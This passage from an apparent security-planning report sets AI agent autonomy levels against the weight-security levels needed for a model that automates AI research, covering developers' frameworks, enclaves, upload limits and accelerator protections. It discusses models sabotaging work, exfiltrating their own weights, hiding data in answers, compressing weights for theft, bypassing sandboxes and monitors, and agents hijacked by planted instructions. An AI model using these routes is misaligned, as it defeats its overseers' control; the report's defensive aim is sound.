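| Delete saved copies of models in training | Only from a backup it cannot reach | Months of work |
| Merge code into the library that all teams use | In part: they can remove the code but must repeat any experiments it spoiled | All 80 staff, at both sites |

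When a researcher must approve each action, they see every command before it runs, and the agent rarely works for more than a few minutes. This is Level 1 if the developer locks the setting so that researchers cannot change it. Otherwise, the agent's possible autonomy is whatever full auto-approve allows, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many experienced users would switch to it.

With full auto-approve, the agent can run overnight. Merging code into the shared library is arguably the most consequential thing it can do alone, because a subtle flaw could spoil experiments for weeks before anyone noticed. No person approves the merge, and no boundary makes the agent stop and ask. People can only watch the logs and intervene, so the system is at Level 4. Epoch AI's rating might well be the same under both settings, because the agent does the same share of the work.

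The developer's third option is to leave auto-approve on but remove three permissions from the agent's account: merging code, reading other teams' results and deleting saved models. The agent then has to ask a researcher for each of these and can do the rest alone. This is Level 3, and it keeps most of the benefit of overnight work.

Choosing among these configurations also requires evidence that the agent can do the job. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on test tasks with no help. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs to work well enough. If the research agent needs a researcher's advice halfway through most experiments, leaving it alone overnight will mainly waste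 computing time. If it passes with no help, the developer still has to decide whether the consequences of a mistake or a takeover are acceptable.

### Writing down the target

The written target should be specific enough for an assessor to find a violation. For the research agent it might read:

The research agent's target is Level 3 on Reavis's scale. It may edit, run and test code on its confined machine for up to 12 hours without human input, with at most 100 copies running at once. A named researcher must approve each merge into the shared library, each request for another team's results and each deletion of a saved model. The agent's account has no standing permission for these actions. Only the security team can change the settings. During a security incident the agent drops to Level 1. The review board approved this target on 5 October 2026, and it lapses if the developer changes the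 agent's model, tools, permissions or network.

Reavis suggests that higher levels should need more senior approval: a business owner at Level 1, a manager and the security team at Level 2, a formal review board at Level 3 and executives at Level 4. He would also review a Level 1 system once a year but a Level 4 system perhaps every week. The lapse clause adapts an idea from Feng and colleagues, who propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy. Each certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

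### Whether one number is enough

An autonomy level describes only one aspect of an AI system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Reavis's own association scores risk on autonomy, how critical the system is, what it can access and how far the damage could spread.

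Anthropic's tool-call ratings show that more autonomous calls can carry less risk. On scales from 1 to 10, automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Calls about moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An organisation that assigned controls by autonomy alone would concentrate them on the health checks.

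The case for a single level is that people can enforce it. An administrator can block any agent above Level 3 from a network, and a board can insist on seeing every Level 4 proposal. With a profile of four or five scores, someone has to decide each time whether low generality makes up for high autonomy, and a team that wants its agent approved can usually argue that it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves want gradations of autonomy, because without them regulators might apply the same standard to an agent that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently.

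The objection is valid for assessing risk, but a rule about who may approve what still needs a single threshold. The developer can use the level to decide sign-off, review and access, and attach the table of actions to guide the choice of controls, so two agents at Level 3 may need quite different safeguards.

When the most consequential action sets the level, one dangerous permission that the agent hardly ever uses can put the whole system at Level 4, so that mostly routine work gets Level 4 reviews. The developer can remove the permission, require a person's approval to use it, or move the action to a second agent with its own account and target level. Moving the action lowers the first agent's level only if the first agent cannot give the second one orders. Otherwise, the first agent can still cause the dangerous action, and the assessor should rate the two as one system.

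## Deciding which security level a target autonomy level calls for

The imaginary developer's research agent has a target autonomy level of 3, and its scope statement calls for WSL5. The developer can't calculate the security level from the autonomy level, so it has to argue for WSL5.

Two arguments link a model's autonomy to the security it needs. The theft argument is that a model that can do AI research without people is worth more to a thief than one that can't. This depends on what the model can do, so it holds even if the developer never lets the model act. The insider argument is that a model with wide access and little supervision can itself commit theft or sabotage, which depends mainly on the permissions the developer gives it.

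### The theft argument

Stealing any model saves the thief the cost of training it, but a model that can do AI research is more valuable because many copies can work on the next model at once. Thiergart and colleagues think such models could enable rapid recursive improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build a better one. They infer that states have strong incentives to acquire these models, so their main case for SL5 is a laboratory close to fully automated research.

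Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly argues that someone with unrestricted access to a model that fully automates AI research, and with enough computing power, might reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time. A thief with few AI chips could not run the model at the scale this requires, but a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the richest states.

The argument is weaker for models that only speed up research. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief with only the weights would get only part of the benefit. This limitation matters less as models improve, because a model that can do all of the research itself could presumably rebuild much of the missing workflow.

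Developers may be close to this point. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measurements, about 90 percent of its model research and development involves "collaboration" with Claude. Collaboration is level 3 on Epoch AI's scale, still far from replacing the staff. But UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has told investors it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, although none of its current models has. An SL5 building takes years to construct, so a developer has to choose the security level for the model it expects to have when the building opens.

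### The insider argument

An agent with an employee's access poses a similar insider threat, and each approval the developer removes is one less chance for a person to stop theft or sabotage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this threat that covers AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Reliance and access are features of the deployment, so a developer could bring a system back below the threshold by removing its access, without changing the model.

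Anthropic recommends compartmentalisation, code review, monitoring, restrictions on what the AI may do, and evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies, but does not attach a RAND level to this threshold. In a 2025 revision of the policy, it explained that the threats from a model able to automate entry-level AI research generally do not depend on anyone stealing weights. Its concern was that the model would sabotage work inside the company, where it already has access.

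Google DeepMind also has a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it cannot rule out the models significantly undermining human control. It periodically assesses the risks of models that reach this threshold, including high-risk uses inside the company, but does not assign them a fixed security level. For its research thresholds, Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels and notes that protecting weights also helps stop a model from exfiltrating itself, though it concedes that RAND did not design the levels for this purpose.

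That concession matters because an agent may have exceptional skill without the other resources that RAND's attacker classes assume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra in the company's highest category for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A locked-down machine that contains a weaker agent may not contain this one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (confined software environments) and monitoring, and to act alone for long periods, could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

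The insider argument therefore leads to limits on the agent that have to be strong enough for the model's skill as well as its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the company evaluates at each stage of development whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The weights stay at the same security level, but their protection also has to work against an attacker who starts inside the network and may be the model itself.

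### Developers' capability thresholds

Three leading developers have published frameworks that link security to what a model can do. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it, but according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version to a new model in late October 2026. OpenAI also has a newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

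| Developer | Capability threshold | Security attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, helps with high-impact cyberattacks, or manipulates people in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at a severe scale | SL2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Has been used to accelerate AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 |
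| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | SL4 |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" safeguards; for the industry, precautions against opportunistic theft |
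| Anthropic | Can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | For the industry, roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | For the industry, roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI, High | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
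| OpenAI, High | Automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel biological or chemical threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |
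| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, builds working exploits of every severity for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems; or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same halt |
| OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same halt |

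Google DeepMind added SL2+ to RAND's scale. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. Google DeepMind adopts the security goals of RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures. A developer could therefore say that a model has SL4 under this framework without having every measure in RAND's SL4 benchmark, so an assessor should ask whether the developer means the goals or the full benchmark.

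Nearly all the thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of what the developer permits it to do. Google DeepMind's SL3 threshold is a partial exception because it requires that people have used the model to accelerate AI development.

Anthropic's test for doubled progress is stricter than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, since doubling the input rarely doubles progress. Anthropic also clarified in July 2026 that the test is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. An agent could therefore do most of a company's research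 while progress continued at its usual pace, and it could then cross the threshold only under the test of replacing the whole research staff.

### SL4 or SL5 for automated research

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks stop at SL4, and OpenAI's thresholds refer to its own standards rather than RAND's levels. The case for SL5 therefore comes from Thiergart and colleagues.

Under RAND's definitions, SL4 is enough if a top state would treat stealing the model as an ordinary operation, but SL5 is needed if the theft would be one of its highest priorities. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that theft will not significantly help even teams backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. It would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other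 as threats to their weights, so the required level could be different. As long as the strongest states remain outside any such regime, this reasoning seems to favour SL5.

Google DeepMind mainly weighs security against how much it hinders innovation. It accepts substantial limits on innovation at the automation threshold because a theft could be catastrophic, but doesn't explain why SL4 is the right balance. One possible defence of SL4 is that SL5 would slow a developer so much that a less careful rival would automate research first. That is a reason to accept a higher risk of theft, but it doesn't make the theft less attractive to a state.

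An assessor can reasonably require SL5 for a model that fully automates AI research, because a rival state would probably want it more than any other commercial asset. For a model that only speeds up research, SL3 or SL4 may be enough, depending on how much the weights are worth without the developer's workflows. If a developer chooses SL4 for full automation, it should record whether it doubts that a rival state would want the model or considers SL5 too expensive. Intelligence about attackers could resolve that doubt, but choosing SL4 because of the expense is a decision to accept risk.

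The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does not define a security standard for its Critical category. OpenAI expected at the time to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it designated Astra as Critical while the 2025 version still applied. An assessor therefore has to find the standard in OpenAI's later documents on each model.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

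All three developers allow competitors' behaviour to affect the security they apply.

Google DeepMind recommends its security levels for the whole field and says they will have limited social value unless everyone adopts them. It can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. In principle, it could therefore accept SL2 for a model that automates AI research if its rivals protected comparable models no better.

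Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the industry, and the SL4 figures are recommendations. Its own plan for automated research includes ambitious research into defending against the best-resourced attackers and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but doesn't specify a RAND security level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy was firmer because Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

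The current policy still has two conditional promises to delay. They cover models that pass the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

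If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. In the more likely case that several companies are close together and some have weak security, neither promise to delay applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind's condition is less strict because an equal level of security satisfies it.

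These clauses rest on the sensible idea that strong security for one model adds little to public safety if a thief can easily get an equally capable one elsewhere. But if each developer uses the others' weak security to justify its own, a state can choose the easiest target among them. The clauses also don't change what an OC5 attacker can do. An assessor should set the required level by the threat and record any reduction based on competitors as an accepted risk. Otherwise, a developer with SL3 in place could report SL5 as met because its rivals have SL2.

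### Where the inference breaks down

GPT-6.1 Terra is a useful test of any rule that derives security level from autonomy level. OpenAI sells the model widely and, as Help Net Security reports, says it meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. An open-weight model could do much the same job with the same permissions. The two agents would have the same autonomy level, but stealing Terra's weights could help a thief break into hardened systems, while the open model's weights are already public.

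Developers who agree to base security on capability may still protect similar models differently. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which it pairs with SL2+. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It is considering how well society could cope, which RAND's classes of attacker don't account for. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified stronger protections.

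Lowering the target autonomy level can't justify lower security for the model weights, because anyone who steals them will not keep the developer's restrictions.

A new target level should still lead to a new capability assessment, which may change the security level. If a developer wants to raise an agent from Level 1 to Level 3 because researchers keep approving its work unchanged, those approvals are evidence that the model can do more of the research alone. Google DeepMind uses its own progress as evidence of capability, alongside formal tests, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's framework covers internal-only agents if they substantially advance the frontier.

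### Four deployments

The table sets model capability against granted autonomy for four invented deployments. Autonomy levels are on Reavis's scale.

| | Low granted autonomy (Level 1 or below) | High granted autonomy (Level 3 or above) |
|---|---|---|
| **Openly published model, below every threshold** | **Library helpdesk.** Drafts replies, which a librarian edits and sends. *Weights:* no secrecy, but check that the copy is genuine. *Actions:* access to the draft folder only. | **Hospital stock agent.** Orders supplies for six hospitals overnight. *Weights:* the same check. *Actions:* firm limits on suppliers, quantities and spending, with a person approving exceptions. |
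| **Covered model, able to automate AI research** | **Research adviser.** Answers scientists' questions and has no tools. *Weights:* SL5. *Actions:* no accounts or connections, and people test its code on confined machines. | **Research agent.** Runs experiments for up to 12 hours alone. *Weights:* SL5, including against the agent itself. *Actions:* limits that would hold against a highly skilled insider. |

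The library gains nothing by hiding weights that anyone can download. A tampered copy could still cause harm, for example by directing readers to a fraudulent website, so the library should compare the file with the publisher's signed fingerprint. Because a librarian reads every reply before it goes out, the helpdesk needs few other controls.

The hospital group can use the same model and make the same check. The only extra protection it needs is against harmful actions by the agent. A forged supplier email might cause the agent to buy the wrong drug or cancel an insulin order, and nobody would notice until morning. Software outside the model therefore needs to limit what the agent can do. If the hospitals train the model further on confidential price lists, the new weights are no longer public and need the same protection as the hospitals' other business secrets, which is far below SL5.

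The research adviser has less autonomy than the stock agent but needs far stronger security for its weights. Stealing it would gain a thief as much as stealing the research agent, because both run on the same kind of model. The adviser's lack of tools greatly reduces what it can do inside the company but doesn't eliminate the insider threat. A scientist who runs code the adviser wrote without reading it is in effect letting the adviser act without approval. The developer should treat that habit as an increase in autonomy, even if the written target is lower.

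The research agent is the imaginary developer's model M. If M can fully automate AI research, the theft argument justifies the WSL5 in the scope statement. If M can only speed up the work, the developer needs another reason for WSL5, such as expecting M's successor to use the same building. The approvals in the Level 3 target protect the company only if M can't bypass them, so the developer has to test the limits against a model as skilled as M, with 100 copies running at once. Anthropic warns that at this stage AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate it, so people who don't depend on M's work should confirm the results that place M above or below a threshold.

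Moving from low to high autonomy changes the limits on actions but not the level of weight security. The covered model needs tighter limits and stronger weight security than the public one, because a more capable model is harder to contain and more valuable to a thief.

The grid doesn't show which systems an agent can reach. Suppose the developer uses an openly published model to maintain the servers that store M. The agent's weights need no secrecy, and it may be too weak to plan a theft, but a state that takes control of it through a document containing malicious instructions can supply the plan. The agent's actions therefore need limits as strict as those on M's actions, and the developer has to include the agent in the SL5 assessment of M's weights.

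## Selecting the SL5 controls that protect the model

The imaginary developer knows what it has to protect (model M, its derivatives and the know-how behind them) and from which attackers. It now needs a list of controls. Nobody has published a complete list for SL5, so the developer has to assemble one:

1. Start from a high-security baseline.
2. Apply the SL5 overlay.
3. Fill in the parameters.
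4. Add controls for any assumptions in the scope statement that the overlay doesn't cover.
5. Record every exclusion and the reason for it.

### The baseline and the overlay

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 overlay on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. IL6 is itself a stack of other documents. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated prototype of a tool for selecting SL5 controls, lists four layers:

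- FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for approving cloud services;
- CNSSI 1253, the rules for choosing controls for national security systems;
- an overlay for classified information;
- FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's own additions.

When two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence. The later value isn't necessarily stricter, so the developer should note each conflict and keep the stricter value unless it has a reason not to.

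Draft 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, is only part of the overlay. It has about forty controls and enhancements, all with long lead times, compared with 262 controls in RAND's guidance for SL3. It leaves the mapping to IL6 for a later revision. Its entries come from ten of the twenty families in NIST's catalogue. None comes from the family for media protection, so a developer that implemented only the draft would have a shielded building but no rule for destroying discarded disks. The draft also has no entries from the families for audit logging or incident response, although the design depends on logs, people who respond to alarms and couriers who carry encrypted drives.

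Until the mapping appears, the developer has to go through the IL6 controls itself and decide which ones the overlay changes. Some controls need adapting for a private company. For example, in the draft's rules for buildings, "SL5-protected information" replaces "classified information", and the developer's own staff levels replace government clearances.

Thiergart and colleagues expect significant refinement of the draft, so the developer should check the Task Force's site for a newer version before starting and record which version it used. Practical experience may also change the requirements. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team behind the draft is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies.

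### Network isolation and signed code

SC-7 sets the boundary of the isolated network, and SC-7(21) sets the boundary of the Weight Enclave where M runs. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Research on M's internals must also happen inside the enclave because it requires direct access to the weights.

Under CM-7(5), the enclave runs only tested and signed programs from an approved list. The draft also forbids interactive coding there, so a researcher studying how M represents a concept can't run one command and use the result to choose the next. They have to write the whole analysis, then wait for it to be tested and signed before running it. This will slow exploratory research considerably, and the developer should expect pressure for exceptions.

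SI-7(15) repeats the check on the accelerator, including for the small compiled programs that perform single operations such as multiplying matrices. An attacker who controls a server can bypass the server's approved list, but the accelerator will still reject unsigned code.

The ban on links between enclaves makes it hard to spread training over several sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* assumes that large training runs need sustained, high-bandwidth communication among many chips. The draft requires any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list distributed training as an open problem and offer one speculative workaround, in which sites train separately and exchange their updates on drives once a day.

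The imaginary developer can avoid that problem by placing its only enclave at site A and using site B as an office. It still needs a link between the sites, and the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series on that link. The devices must come from different suppliers, and each must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. If one supplier's firmware has a flaw, the other device's encryption still protects the traffic.

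The draft doesn't settle whether this is enough against a state, which may have someone inside both suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that devices certified by the US National Security Agency may be preferable if the government cooperates. Putting two devices in series also makes the link less reliable, since a failure in either one cuts it. The draft does not yet have a settled design for redundancy.

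This doubt matters less given the scope statement. The link carries M's answers and the staff's research, but not M's weights, and the developer is protecting research only against OC3 attackers, who are unlikely to break two good encryption devices. But the scope also covers an OC5 attacker altering the weights, and such an attacker could send commands into site A if they broke the link's encryption. The developer should therefore treat everything that arrives from site B as possibly hostile, and let no one there change the weights.

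All Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone (the hardened area around the isolated network) must run through an alarmed, hardened conduit, even if it is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as a measure for nearby connections. But M's answers to site B would seem to count as Weight Enclave traffic, and few developers could run an alarmed conduit between cities. The developer and the assessor need to agree on how the rule applies here before anyone signs a lease.

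### The outbound limit

SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test whether it can. To meet this requirement, the draft relies mainly on hardware that limits how fast data can leave the Weight Enclave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had already argued that the size of model weights might make them easier to secure. A limit on upload speed can stop an attacker who has already broken in, even if nobody notices the attempted theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses outbound limits.

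The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the outbound rate. If M has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights total 8 × 10¹² bits.

- At 1 Mbit/s, they take 8 × 10⁶ seconds to leave, or about 93 days.
- At 10 kbit/s, they take 8 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 25 years.

An upload limit can't be lower than a service's legitimate output, so a popular public service needs a high one. A service that emits a million tokens a second at 32 bits each sends out 32 Mbit/s. If all of that output were weights, a full copy would leave in about three days. A thief who hid the weights in plausible answers, using one bit in every hundred, would need about 290 days. According to one reply in the discussion under *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a core assumption of the method is that total output and weights are of comparable size. This service wouldn't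 meet that assumption, because in a year it would output more than a hundred times the size of its weights.

Better encoding reduces the size of the output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of about 17 bits per token, since choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,277 takes log₂ 100,277 ≈ 16.6 bits. The paper also reports compressing chat text to about a tenth of that bound with a small language model adapted to the topic. The sender and receiver both run the model, which lets them encode predictable words in very few bits. The method is fragile because a tiny numerical difference between the two copies can garble all the text after it.

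M's output is much smaller than a public service's. Suppose each of the 100 copies of the research agent produces 50 tokens a second:

100 × 50 × 17 bits = 85 kbit/s

If nine-tenths of the tokens are M's working notes, software in the enclave can remove them and send only the conclusions at 8.5 kbit/s, which is under a limit of 10 kbit/s. Compressing the remaining text to a tenth of its size would bring the rate under 1 kbit/s. The notes may be the best record of what the agent was doing, so the developer should keep them inside the enclave, where reviewers can consult them.

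Thiergart and colleagues suggest going further by having the covered model send out only high-level plans, which weaker models outside the enclave carry out. Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version of this division of labour. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its attempt. The stronger Claude Opus answered them, passing only ten bits to Haiku, which then revised its work. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

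The result is weaker evidence about research than these figures suggest. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23 percent with Opus's answers, but it had already recovered 19 percent by answering its own questions. Opus also had the correct solution, which nobody has for an open research problem, so the developer shouldn't plan its limit around ten-bit answers.

#### Compressed weights

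Thieves can compress data too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that ordinary compression keeps a model fast to run, which a thief doesn't need. They stored each group of weights as a reference to a shared table of typical values, then retrained the model to recover lost performance. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank to 1.15 bits per parameter, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent. Retraining took one billion tokens, around 0.01 percent of the original training data.

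They call this 16-fold compression because the original used 16 bits per parameter. Compared with M's 8 bits, it would be about sevenfold. They also suggest that larger models may compress further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base that projection on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but they did not show that the compressed model still worked.

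| Outbound limit | 8 bits per parameter | 1.15 bits | 0.1 bits (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Mbit/s | 3 days | 10 hours | 52 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 3.6 years | 116 days |
| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | 36 years | 3.2 years |

Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model still works after this much compression. But the draft calls for limits that make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and an OC5 operation can last several years. With a limit of 10 kbit/s, a developer that considered only uncompressed weights would expect 25 years of protection and might get less than four. For M, a limit near 1 kbit/s is much safer, and the estimate above suggests that the research agent could work within it.

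Compression also gives monitors less time to detect a theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39 percent of the time and a 13-day theft about 87 percent. A state that has taken over the monitoring system can push *p* close to zero, so the developer should choose a limit that makes theft slow enough even if nothing is detected.

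#### Small models and other ways out

The scope statement includes M's distilled versions. A thief could extract a version with ten billion parameters, a hundredth of M's size, in 93 days at 10 kbit/s without compression. At 1 kbit/s it would take two and a half years, or 133 days if the thief compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter. According to the draft, the developer needs alternative controls if covered models are not much larger than the necessary output. The developer might put the small version in its own enclave with a lower limit, or decide not to make one.

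*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a limit works only if it covers every outbound connection from every place that stores the weights. That includes backups, test servers and the encrypted drives that the draft allows for large transfers. M's weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The security of these transfers depends on who holds the keys, who signs out the drives and whether two people have to be present.

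A thief who gets data past the bandwidth limit has only reached the wider isolated network and must still get the data out of the building. This second barrier matters more for research than for weights, because ten pages of notes, compressed as described in Rinberg et al., would leave the enclave in about a second at 10 kbit/s.

### What the accelerators lack

An accelerator has to hold M's weights unencrypted while it computes. In an ordinary server, the central processor hands work to the accelerator and may be able to read its memory, so anyone who controls the server can copy the weights. SC-49 requires the accelerator to control access to its own memory. The steps are as follows:

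1. Encrypted data arrives at the accelerator.
2. The accelerator shuts the server out of the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and computes.
4. It encrypts the result, then lets the server back in to collect it.

Other controls support this one. Each accelerator has an identity key that the manufacturer built in, and accelerators check each other's identity before exchanging data (IA-3). They encrypt the traffic between them (SC-8(1)) and reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed (SI-7(10)). Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores as well as the key store, because the cores process unencrypted data (SR-9).

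When Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, commercial accelerators did only part of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relied on the server's processor to verify code and isolate memory. Thiergart and colleagues also found no defence against composition attacks, in which someone uses approved operations in an unapproved order. Suppose one signed program copies a block of memory and another writes a block to the output, both for legitimate purposes. An attacker who controls the server can run the first on the weights and the second on the copy, and both signatures will be valid.

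There are two candidate remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the accelerator's firmware confirm that tasks run in an approved sequence, but developers can't add this without the chip maker's help. A developer can instead merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that no program leaks data, alone or in combination with the others. This takes more engineering but doesn't need the chip maker's help. It isn't yet known whether either remedy works for training, inference and research on a model's internals. Inference is presumably the easiest case because it repeats the same operations.

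SA-4 requires the purchase contract to include these features. The developer has to negotiate that contract while the vendor is still designing the chip. On delivery, SR-5(2) requires tests on a sample of accelerators to check that the server can't read protected memory, that the identity proofs are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Sampling will find a flaw that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few modified chips. If an attacker modified 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the developer tested 500 at random, the sample would include a modified chip only about 5 percent of the time, and the tests might still not reveal the modification.

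### Buildings and staff

A Red Zone is soundproofed, has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and contains no wireless devices. It can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops one person from following another (PE-3(8)). Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, as it presumably is in a room of running servers.

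The draft also requires shielding against radio emissions around the Red Zone and the racks that run covered models. The racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels between 1 kHz and 10 GHz, which cuts their power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues say the shielding is needed because states can extract information from stray emissions, and because an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send messages. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels when the building has its own shielding.

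PS-2 assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. PS-3 sets the screening, which starts at every level with a disclosure form based on the one for US government clearances. SenL-4 and SenL-5 add interviews with the person and their references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. People at SenL-3 and above must also report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 face restrictions on later employment.

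PE-2(3) lets only SenL-5 staff enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This is stricter than it looks because every place where staff can use the isolated network, including ordinary offices, has to be inside a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule requires each of the 80 researchers who use M to have SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 escort all day. But SenL-5 is the level for the custodians of the weights, and most of the 80 never need access to them. If the developer clears everyone to SenL-5, the level no longer identifies a small, closely watched group. A separate, stricter zone for the enclave would make more sense, but the developer would have to justify it as a departure from the draft.

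Private vetting is the draft's first open question. A company can consult only the sources the law allows, which presumably exclude intelligence files on who is working for whom. Better screening will catch some spies, but a recruit with a clean history and a real degree can pass repeated interviews. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. To involve the state, they suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens equally well, and how closely a company may monitor staff under privacy laws such as those of California and Illinois.

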